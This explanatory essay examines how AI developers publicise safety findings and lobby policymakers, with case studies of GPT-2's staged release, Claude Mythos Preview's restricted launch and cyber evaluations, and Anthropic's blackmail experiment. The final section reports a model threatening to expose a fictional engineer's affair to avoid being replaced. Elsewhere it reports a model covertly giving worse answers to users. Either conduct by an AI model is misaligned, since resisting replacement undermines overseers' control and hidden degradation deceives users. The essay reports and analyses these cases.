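# Norms for how AI developers publicise safety research and engage policymakers and the public

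## What developers say about AI risk, and to whom

AI safety research measures or reduces the harm that artificial intelligence systems may do. Some of it tests whether a model (the trained program that runs a product such as ChatGPT) can help a person build a weapon or break into a computer network. Some looks for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users, and some develops safeguards. Universities, charities and government institutes do this research, as do the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, of which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are the best known. These companies sell AI systems, study the dangers of those systems, announce their findings to the press and brief the officials who may regulate them.

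Developers do so much of this research because they have the models and computing power it requires. Before a model is released, nobody else can test it without the developer's permission. Experiments on large models also take more computing power than most universities have. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI could identify none from academia. In a survey from the same year, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the processors that train and run AI models) at a time, and 85% of respondents reported no budget for cloud computing.

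*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. The companies can study what those people ask, which outsiders mostly can't. Anthropic's Clio system, for example, analyses conversations in bulk to find coordinated misuse that no single conversation would reveal (De, Lima and Zou, *What is Safety?*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues' evidence that state-associated groups use AI tools in cyberattacks comes from security analyses by AI companies.

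Experts value this access but also distrust it. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study with specialists in AI safety and ethics, three participants questioned the rigour and neutrality of industry research. Another thought there was also prejudice against traditional academia, with people in AI safety doubting that it produces good research.

Tobacco and asbestos companies studied their own products and concealed what they found for decades. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that technology is a harder case, because the industry that regulation might restrain also generates and controls the data that regulators need. They compare it to a world in which only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had sound legal reasons to keep it private. Most of their evidence concerns social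 media, and the comparison with AI is imperfect because anyone can buy access to a released chatbot and test it, whereas outsiders have had almost no tools for probing the algorithm behind a news feed. Unlike the tobacco companies, frontier AI developers also sometimes publicise alarming findings about their own products.

### Channels and audiences

A technical paper goes mainly to other researchers. A system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards, goes to researchers, large customers and officials. Blog posts, press briefings, interviews and social media present the same findings to everyone else, more briefly and with fewer caveats. These are all forms of publicity, while outreach is a company's direct dealings with policymakers and the public through private briefings, testimony, lobbying and campaign money.

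The material that a curious reader finds first is mostly announcement and opinion. De and colleagues searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability" and collected 75 documents from the top results. They classed 38 as updates, 28 as perspective pieces and only 9 as help or research documents. (A search ranking is no census, and papers that the companies host elsewhere would not turn up in it.)

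Testimony reaches a smaller but more powerful audience. Developers often combine reassurance with warning. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, for example, told the US Congress that the benefits of the company's tools so far "vastly outweigh the risks", and in the same appearance urged it to regulate AI.

Companies in the United States file reports of what they spend on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology firm, as Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Filings for the same quarter show $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The $7.5 million in that headline includes the chipmaker Nvidia and comes from a watchdog group's analysis, POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company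 Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). This total calls for some caution because the three companies' filings add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, which would make the companies hard to compare but don't explain why the sum is lower. Separate reporting supports the rise in spending. Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending, to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

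The subjects of this lobbying overlap with safety research. Infobae reports that OpenAI contacted Congress, the White House and federal departments about cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models and frameworks for safety oversight. So OpenAI both tests its own models for dangerous abilities and lobbies on how government should treat such tests. Fortune (2026) reports that 307 lobbyists worked for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

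Campaign contributions are even larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that in the run-up to the 2026 midterms, AI developers, executives and investors put more than $180 million into super PACs and "dark money" groups with ties to the industry. Super PACs spend money to influence elections, and dark money groups do so without disclosing their donors. Their advertisements can help determine which policymakers companies present safety findings to, even if the advertisements never mention those findings.

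### Reasons to warn and reasons to reassure

Warning about AI risk can seriously harm a company's business. In June 2026 the US government moved to halt the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, PYMNTS reports. Anthropic's own disclosures may or may not have contributed to that decision, but the episode shows that a reputation for danger can keep a product off the market. Warnings may also deter customers and be used against the company in court.

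A developer can also benefit from warning about AI risk. The same ability often makes a model both dangerous and useful. A model that finds security flaws for a criminal can find them for a bank, so a company that announces the danger also advertises the product. Warnings can also build support for rules that happen to suit the company. For example, a law that requires months of expensive testing burdens a rich developer less than a small rival. *Regulatory capture* is when rules come to serve the companies they should restrain.

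Developers can gain from reassuring people about AI risk, because reassurance calms buyers and weakens the case for regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) draws a parallel with tobacco, where an industry facing regulation gained from denying risks, muddying the evidence and delaying action. A company can also warn about one risk while playing down another. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes executives who stressed catastrophic scenarios (mass death or very large damage) and deflected attention from more immediate concerns such as job losses. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), a close reading of two corporate texts about human-level AI, found that the texts make real concessions to risk but remain optimistic overall and give the company a central part in the future they describe.

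All of these companies therefore have a *conflict of interest* when they speak about AI risk, meaning a financial or institutional tie that could bias their judgement, whether or not it does. The concern has a basis in medicine, where researchers have linked ties to drug companies with biased results, altered research agendas and a greater willingness to adopt those companies' drugs, according to *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025). With AI, though, a developer's financial interest could lead it to either overstate or understate the risk. That interest is a reason to examine the developer's statements more closely, but it does not show in which direction they might be biased.

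Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *What AI companies can do today to help*, offers a test for decisions that a company presents as good for humanity: "Could this same decision be justified by just wanting to commercialize successfully?" The test is useful but too broad, because customers want products that behave well and so a good deal of honest safety work would fail it. Karnofsky adds that if responsible conduct brings a company good publicity and good recruits, then enough people must care about the risks to make that conduct commercially worthwhile. He is more worried about hype. He thinks the message that spreads easily is that AI is powerful and scary and that people like oneself had better be the ones to build it. He also discloses that his wife works at Anthropic, used to work at OpenAI and holds equity in both.

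De and colleagues give the fullest account of what companies write under these pressures, drawing on 75 documents. The companies list risks from biased outputs to bioweapons and spread responsibility across developers, users, governments and civil society, but they are vague about who should answer for an actual harm. They ask for regulation and also for limits on it. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law. De and colleagues conclude that such language presents the companies as the natural stewards of AI and leaves less room for outside oversight.

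That reading is plausible, but the documents allow others. Anthropic's stated reason for narrow rules was that burdensome ones could discredit the whole cause of preventing catastrophe. A company could write that because it cared only about catastrophe or because it wanted to avoid regulation. Google wrote that for some contentious uses of AI it would be undemocratic to let companies alone set the standards. It would be odd for a company seeking control to volunteer this, though De and colleagues think it strengthens Google's claim to set standards in routine cases by marking the others as exceptions. The study has no comparison group, such as car makers or government agencies, and De and colleagues grant that their interpretations do not generalise. They also finished collecting documents in July 2025, before the 2026 agent incidents and calls for a slower pace. Their work is good evidence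 of what companies emphasise, but it can't show what anyone at the companies believed.

### Four questions about a risk statement

People who argue about company statements on AI risk tend to mix up four questions: whether a statement is true, whether it is sincere, whether it misleads by omission, and whether the audience can check it.

It is easiest to judge whether a statement is true when it reports a measurement, but many statements about AI risk do not. Altman's claim about benefits and risks requires weighing unlike things, and "this model could help a novice make a weapon" is a forecast that almost no later event would prove false. For such statements, it is more useful to ask whether the evidence supports the speaker's confidence.

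A company has no single mind, so whether its statement is sincere depends in practice on whether the people who wrote and approved it believed it. Outsiders rarely find out unless internal documents surface. Sincerity also settles less than people on either side of these disputes tend to assume, because a sincere speaker can be wrong or can unknowingly leave out half of the story.

A hypothetical developer runs two tests on a new model. In the first, people directly ask for help making a poison, and the model refuses 99 times out of 100. In the second, people spend an hour trying to persuade it, and it helps 40 times out of 100. The company announces that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with poisons. The figure is correct, and the spokesperson, who has seen only the first set of results, believes it. But readers conclude that the model is far safer than the company's own data suggest.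 If the company had announced only that the model helped 40% of the time, without mentioning the hour of persuasion, it would have misled readers in the opposite direction.

*Selective publication* is habitual omission of this kind, where a company releases some findings and withholds others according to how they make it look. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspect it in one case. Facebook employees published a paper that reported a large fall in hate speech after the platform banned several key accounts at once. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed, so outsiders can't tell whether this was the company's first attempt or only the first that seemed to work. The researchers think the second is more likely, but complain that they have no record that would prove it.

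Omission can start before there is any finding to hold back. *Agenda influence* is the power to decide which questions a field studies, through money, access, hiring or attention. It requires no dishonesty, since a company can fund researchers whose interests already suit it. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) claims that industry's dominance already affects what AI safety researchers investigate.

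Audiences differ in how well they can check a developer's statements. A newspaper reader can check almost nothing. A university group can probe a released model, but without industrial-scale computing it may be unable to reproduce or challenge a claim about a frontier system, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues. An outside evaluator (a body other than the developer that tests a model or investigates an incident) may see more, but the developer usually sets the terms. Policymakers can seldom wait until claims are easier to check. They face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

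Developers sometimes have a good reason to keep details secret. An *information hazard* is true information that could help someone do harm if published, such as the exact wording that made the model in the example output its recipe. (Google's documents use the phrase differently, for misinformation that an AI system produces.) Withholding such details may be responsible, but it also makes the developer's claim harder to check, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether the hazard is real or a convenient excuse.

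### The cases

The cases run from 2019 to late 2026, and they make different parts of the four questions hard to answer. OpenAI with GPT-2 and Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview held a model back and publicly explained why, so outsiders had to judge a danger that they could not examine. Anthropic's blackmail experiment attracted heavy press coverage, so it is a good case for checking whether news reports preserve an experiment's conditions, and studies of readers help to show how such messages affect them. The cases on unpublished findings, company influence over the research agenda and undisclosed funding all concern things that the audience never hears. In reports on attacks and agent incidents, a company describes its own failure. Sincerity is hardest to judge when companies call for regulation or a slower pace, because the policy they ask for may also benefit them. Anthropic's stock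 prospectus and a California law involve legal duties, which apply whatever the motive. Proposed codes of conduct are useful only to the extent that they would have changed what happened in cases like these.

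## The withheld models GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, but declined to release the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. In April 2026 Anthropic kept a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale because it was so good at breaking into software. Critics accused both companies of exaggerating the danger for publicity. Most outsiders could not examine the models at first, but better evidence has since appeared, because OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 in full and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own tests on Mythos Preview.

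### GPT-2's nine-month release

GPT-2 predicted the next word of a text, and by repeating this it could continue a prompt for a page or more. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI released a technical paper and a version less than a tenth of the size, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

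OpenAI hedged a good deal in that post, calling the decision an experiment, writing that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledging that other researchers could reproduce the model. It also disclosed that its staff had hand-picked the sample texts and that a good sample usually took a few tries. Little of this hesitation appeared in the headlines. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to release the model, describes a flurry of coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release", a phrase that OpenAI's post does not use.

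It is unclear how far OpenAI encouraged the more frightening version when it briefed the press. One day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that the media had already discussed the model widely, and he praised a thorough article in The Verge. Coverage that quick and detailed suggests some reporters had advance notice. But the timeline OpenAI published in August lists no press briefings, though it does list testimony to Congress and a dinner about publication norms.

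The company then released the model in stages. (Its first posts gave slightly lower parameter counts for the three smaller versions.)

| Month in 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI released or shared with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and sampling code |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes; selected partners could use the two larger versions |
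| August | 774 million | First report on misuse; a template agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Updated report and a tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

During those nine months OpenAI's staff monitored public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that they found no direct misuse. They did find people discussing misuse, but these people showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention after the launch had prompted the discussion. If they were right, OpenAI's warning had drawn the attention of some would-be abusers. Solaiman and colleagues also conceded that monitoring public forums would reveal little about governments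 or skilled criminals.

OpenAI's partners found more cause for concern. Researchers at Cornell University showed people news articles written by GPT-2 and selected by a person. According to OpenAI, 72% of one group judged these articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained the model further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

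OpenAI released the full model anyway, partly because it seemed to add little danger beyond the version already in circulation. In a further Cornell survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the earlier version. Other organisations had also released larger models since August, and OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

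Critics had objected from the first day. Among the reactions Packt collected, the machine learning researcher Anima Anandkumar told OpenAI's Jack Clark that the company was spreading fear and making its results impossible to reproduce. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, called the announcement a "win-win-win" for OpenAI because the work was good, withholding the model made the work look even more impressive, and the company got to talk about saving the world. Crootof (2019) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that others suggested OpenAI rename itself "ClosedAI".

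The model was nevertheless an advance. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled searching through an earlier dialogue system's output for one plausible sentence, and being shocked by GPT-2's coherent story about unicorns. Some other developers took the concern seriously enough to do the same as OpenAI. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the largest version of their own text generator, and Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, reproduced GPT-2 and then decided not to publish it. A group at Brown University did publish a similar model. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, so withholding the model could at most have caused a delay.

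The critics were right that the immediate danger was small. Solaiman and colleagues themselves concluded that threats from less skilled abusers were "not as immediate as we previously thought". The delay may still have helped, because the full model was unavailable for most of the period in which OpenAI looked for misuse, and OpenAI's fear may have been sincere. Crootof uses the term "pretext problem" for the worry that a developer will overstate a risk to justify secrecy that serves its own interests. She proposes that developers explain what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can judge whether the reasons are credible. OpenAI did this fairly well. It said what it feared, released smaller versions for people to test, and reported evidence that weakened its own case. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended staged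 release four years later.

### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who both signed the GPT-2 announcement, later co-founded Anthropic. When Anthropic withheld its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, it feared cyberattacks. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is code that uses it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, claimed that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It said that in a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

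Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were meant to fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. It promised a public report within 90 days. It also said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

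*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presented Anthropic's technical evidence on the same day. The researchers had previously asked Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, to turn vulnerabilities it had found in Firefox into working exploits. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. They also wrote that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to produce an exploit overnight and found a complete one in the morning.

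Some caveats in this technical post are missing from the announcement. Anthropic told the public without qualification that the model had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, but Carlini and colleagues wrote in the post that they could not be certain of the severity. Human reviewers had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, and the figure of thousands depended on the rest turning out similarly. The announcement also featured a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, without mentioning that Carlini and colleagues judged it not critical and thought it would be hard to exploit.

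Outsiders could check very little because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities remained unpatched. Publishing them would have given attackers a list of targets, a clear information hazard. As a partial substitute, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short strings calculated from files, for some of the hidden documents. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that the company had that exact file in April. Until then, the hash reveals nothing about the contents, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files could even be empty.

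The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman called Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview a "terrifying warning sign" and wrote that such a tool, if widely available, would let any criminal or terrorist hack major infrastructure. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, governments wanted independent verification. The AI Security Institute could provide some, because it had early access to the model and had tested models' hacking skills since 2023. The US government's move in June was against Fable, a later Anthropic model of the same class.

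### Were the test conditions too easy?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, published *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* the day after the announcement. He objected that Anthropic had made the model's task easier than a real attack by turning off "sandboxing". A browser runs each web page's code in a sandbox, which stops a malicious page from reaching the rest of the computer.

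He was right about the Firefox experiment. Carlini and colleagues explain in a footnote that their test imitated part of Firefox without the sandbox and other defences, so the 181 exploits would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer. But Opus 4.6 had faced the same conditions and succeeded only twice, so the missing sandbox can't explain the difference between the models. Carlini and colleagues also described another browser exploit, in which Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities and escaped the sandboxes, though outsiders could not verify this in April.

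The AI Security Institute's tests provided more independent evidence. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, which testers estimate would take humans 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all attempts, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time.

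These conditions were also easy in some respects. The Institute told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. No defenders were watching the simulated network, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would set off an alarm. The testers concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

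Marcus's objection therefore holds in a narrower form. The model's ability to attack was real and new, but none of these tests showed it defeating an organisation that was defending itself. Friedman's fear that any criminal could hack any major infrastructure went well beyond the evidence.

### What cheaper models could already do

Marcus also argued that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could already do a fair amount of what Mythos Preview did. The main evidence came from an experiment in which Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE tested eight cheap models on a vulnerability in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had publicised. *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, an essay by the technology and work writer Cal Newport, reports that all eight found it. Newport also presented a similar claim from the head of the AI company Hugging Face as a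 separate result, but a reader pointed out beneath the essay that the claim referred to the same experiment.

The same reader quoted a caveat from AISLE's report. AISLE had shown the models the faulty piece of code directly, often with a hint about what to look for, and it regarded the results as an upper bound on how they would do by themselves. Mythos Preview had to find the flaw in a whole project, which is much harder.

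Still, Anthropic also gave its model some help. Carlini and colleagues first had a model rank the files in each project by how likely they were to contain a flaw, then assigned different copies of the model to different files. AISLE argued that a good automated system could narrow the search the rest of the way for a weaker model. That is plausible, but AISLE's experiment did not test it.

The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further than Marcus, saying in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it is "just not true" that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. This is some evidence against Schneier, but it isn't conclusive, because Anthropic cites the comparison in its own favour and Mozilla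 may have searched harder the second time.

Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they had worried most about the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into exploits and combine them into complete attacks, and that this was a main reason for the restricted release. AISLE's experiment provides little evidence about that ability. The objection therefore weakens the most widely repeated claim, about finding flaws, but largely doesn't affect the better reason for withholding the model.

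### A leap or a step

Marcus and Newport both called the model an incremental improvement. Newport pointed out that in a 2024 experiment GPT-4 had exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities that researchers gave it. Anthropic had also announced, in language much like that of the Mythos announcement, that Opus 4.6 found over 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities. On one cybersecurity benchmark Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which Newport considered only solid progress. He suggested that the new model might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned to do better on a few benchmarks.

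Part of this disagreement comes from what people choose to measure. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model completes each one, independently, 90% of the time. It will finish the whole attack in about 3% of attempts (0.9^32). If its success rate per step rises to 96%, it will finish in about 27%, so a modest improvement at each step makes a rare event fairly common. The Institute's simulation is messier than this, but its results have the same pattern. The rise in the average number of completed steps, from 16 to 22, looks incremental, but the rise in complete attacks, which are mostly what an attacker cares about, from none to 3 in 10 looks like a leap.

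Further results in May made Newport's suggestion about tuning hard to maintain. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second simulation, focused on industrial equipment, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The Institute had estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview substantially exceeded that trend, but the Institute did not know whether this was the start of a faster one.

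OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend too. It finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview's score from April. (*OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (Axios, 2026) reported an earlier result of 2 of 10.) Ten attempts are too few to rank models closely, because three successes are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. But GPT-5.5 was clearly in the same range as Mythos Preview, and *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) stressed that the public could already use it.

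Anthropic had predicted in April that such abilities would soon spread, and with GPT-5.5 they did. But because a rival's product matched Mythos Preview within about a month, critics could fairly call the model "incremental" relative to the rest of the industry, though not in what it could do. The restriction also protected people for less time than many had hoped. Axios reported that defenders' head start was shrinking faster than expected.

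### How many of the flaws were real?

Even a short head start is valuable if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic had promised to publish results within 90 days, and it published the first after 45. In this May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), it reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic had also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of its findings in these projects as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those findings. They confirmed that 90.6% were real vulnerabilities, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them.

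That is a good result for an automated search, but less impressive than the 89% agreement on severity that Carlini and colleagues reported in April. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the April figure covered exact agreement at all levels of severity. If the 62.4% holds for the remaining findings, the total will be nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. The original claim of "thousands" therefore looks roughly right, though Anthropic didn't have the evidence in April to state it so firmly.

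By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, and they had patched only 75. Anthropic said that it was still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws, and that maintainers were overwhelmed. Some had asked it to slow down.

After about five months, the security analyst Patrick Garrity looked again, comparing Anthropic's claims with its public ledger of vulnerabilities (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). The company counted 26,153 findings of all severities, and the ledger listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that serious. Anthropic's dashboard also contradicted its ledger, showing 421 patched findings, more than twice as many. Garrity works for VulnCheck,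 which sells information about vulnerabilities, so he too has an interest in the subject. But anyone can repeat his comparison, and he agrees that AI tools are valuable for finding flaws.

The low number of fixes shows that the restricted release had given open-source maintainers much less protection than the number of findings suggested. It doesn't show that the findings were false, since a real vulnerability can sit in a queue for months. The gap in severity ratings is more damaging to Anthropic's original claim, because the people who know the software best thought the model's ratings were too high.

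Schneier complains that Anthropic withholds the details and "just says 'trust us'". This objection has weakened as the ledger has grown, but most of the findings still don't appear in it. Partners' favourable reports should also be read with some caution, because Anthropic chose the partners and gave them free use of the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who tests a model early, partly so that testers would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

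### The charge of "fear-based marketing"

Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, dismissed Anthropic's presentation of Mythos as "fear-based marketing". He had an obvious interest in saying so, and critics had made almost the same accusation against OpenAI in 2019.

The announcement worked as marketing. Schneier calls Project Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and says that many news outlets repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. Anthropic associated its model with some of the world's largest companies and published the price they would pay once the free use ran out. Carlini and colleagues ended their technical post with a list of job openings, and OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement had also ended with a note that the company was hiring. But Anthropic gave up whatever it could have earned by selling its best model to everyone.

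The way Anthropic ended the restriction raises the pretext problem again. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for the general release of such a model. In June it released two versions of a successor, as *Behold Mythos!* describes. Selected partners got Claude Mythos 5, and the public got Claude Fable 5, the same model with added safeguards. Separate programs screened each request to Fable and either blocked those about hacking, biology or chemistry or passed them to a weaker model. Either Anthropic had improved its safeguards enough within a few weeks, or its standard for "strong enough" was lower than the May statement implied.

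Fable's safeguards also covered requests that mattered more to Anthropic's competitors than to criminals. The model blocked attempts at distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. When users asked for help building advanced AI, it gave them worse answers without telling them, though Anthropic disclosed this practice in the system card. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called the practice "shockingly hostile", and Anthropic soon changed the model to openly refuse such requests or pass them on. There may be a safety reason to limit help with building powerful AI, but when a company restricts both a dangerous ability and its own competitors in the same product, it is harder for outsiders to believe that safety is the only motive.

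OpenAI then took a similar step. In September 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own risk framework, reserved the model's full cyber functions for a small group of testers, and released a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests. The simpler explanation for why OpenAI adopted a kind of restriction it had mocked is that models had become dangerous enough to warrant one, though a cynic could say it had seen how well the tactic worked for Anthropic. The Institute's results, which do not depend on either company's marketing, support the simpler explanation.

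So Altman's charge is right only in that the announcement was good publicity for Anthropic. Parts of the announcement were overstated, but Anthropic did not invent the danger for marketing. The larger question of whether warnings in general serve as marketing comes up again with the companies' calls for regulation.

### The Institute and Mythos 5.1

Newport had concluded that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone can verify them independently. The Institute did much of that verification for Mythos Preview, starting before the model's deployment.

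The Institute may not have had the same opportunity with a later model. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had not received access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Responding for the government, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told City AM that the Institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and other developers, and that no country could tackle these risks alone. That reply neither confirms nor denies the report. The article quotes Anthropic as saying that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", in response to a departing researcher who had accused it of recklessness, but includes no reply from the company about the Institute's access.

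On 6 October Anthropic announced a wider programme through which qualifying security professionals can apply to use Mythos 5.1 and other models with fewer restrictions. This will let more outsiders test the model's abilities, but tests that begin after a release come too late to influence the company's decision whether to release the model, or to correct its first announcement before the press repeats it.

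## Anthropic's blackmail experiment and its press coverage

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4, often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to replace it, by threatening to reveal the engineer's affair. Anthropic had designed the test so that the model could only make the threat or accept its replacement. The company soon published the test's design in detail, along with the test's code, so outsiders can compare most public claims about the experiment with what the researchers did. They could not make such comparisons when OpenAI first withheld GPT-2 or when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview.

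### Three paragraphs in a system card

The finding first appeared in a three-paragraph passage of the Claude 4 system card. Anthropic had asked Opus 4 to act as an assistant at an invented company and given it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also used the system prompt (standing instructions given to a model before its task) to instruct Opus 4 to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values, Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

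The most important condition is in the last paragraph of the passage. Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical ways of arguing for its survival, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, so Anthropic removed those options and left it only blackmail or accepting its replacement. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit" and wrote that they did not seem to reflect a tendency in ordinary contexts. Both this description and the 84% figure can be true, because the behaviour was rare across Anthropic's tests as a whole but common in the scenarios its staff had built to provoke it.

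Some headlines gave the blackmail rate without the condition attached to it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the figure as "84% of rollouts". AI researchers use "rollout" to mean one run of a model through a task, but most people use it to mean a product launch, so the headline could suggest that Claude blackmails people nearly everywhere it is released. The headline also cited an independent safety researcher for the claim that the model "engages in strategic deception more than any other frontier model". Those words match a summary in the system card by Apollo Research, a testing organisation, but Apollo was describing an early version of Opus 4. Anthropic thought most of Apollo's result came from a flaw it had since largely fixed, though it had not repeated the same tests on the final model.

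The headline of Nolan (2025), *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, might make readers picture a real engineer, but the summary explained that the test was fictional. The body of the Fortune (2025) article described the model as "denied ethical options", which is the most important condition of the test.

The coverage also made Claude look unusually dangerous at a time when only Anthropic had published such a test. In *Claude 4 You*, Zvi quotes David Manheim's comparison to a car company that is the only one to publicly track how many people its cars kill. That company would look monstrously unsafe, but it would also have the clearest incentive to improve. Reporters have no percentage to put in a headline when a company publishes nothing, and Fortune noted that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for releasing models with late or missing system cards.

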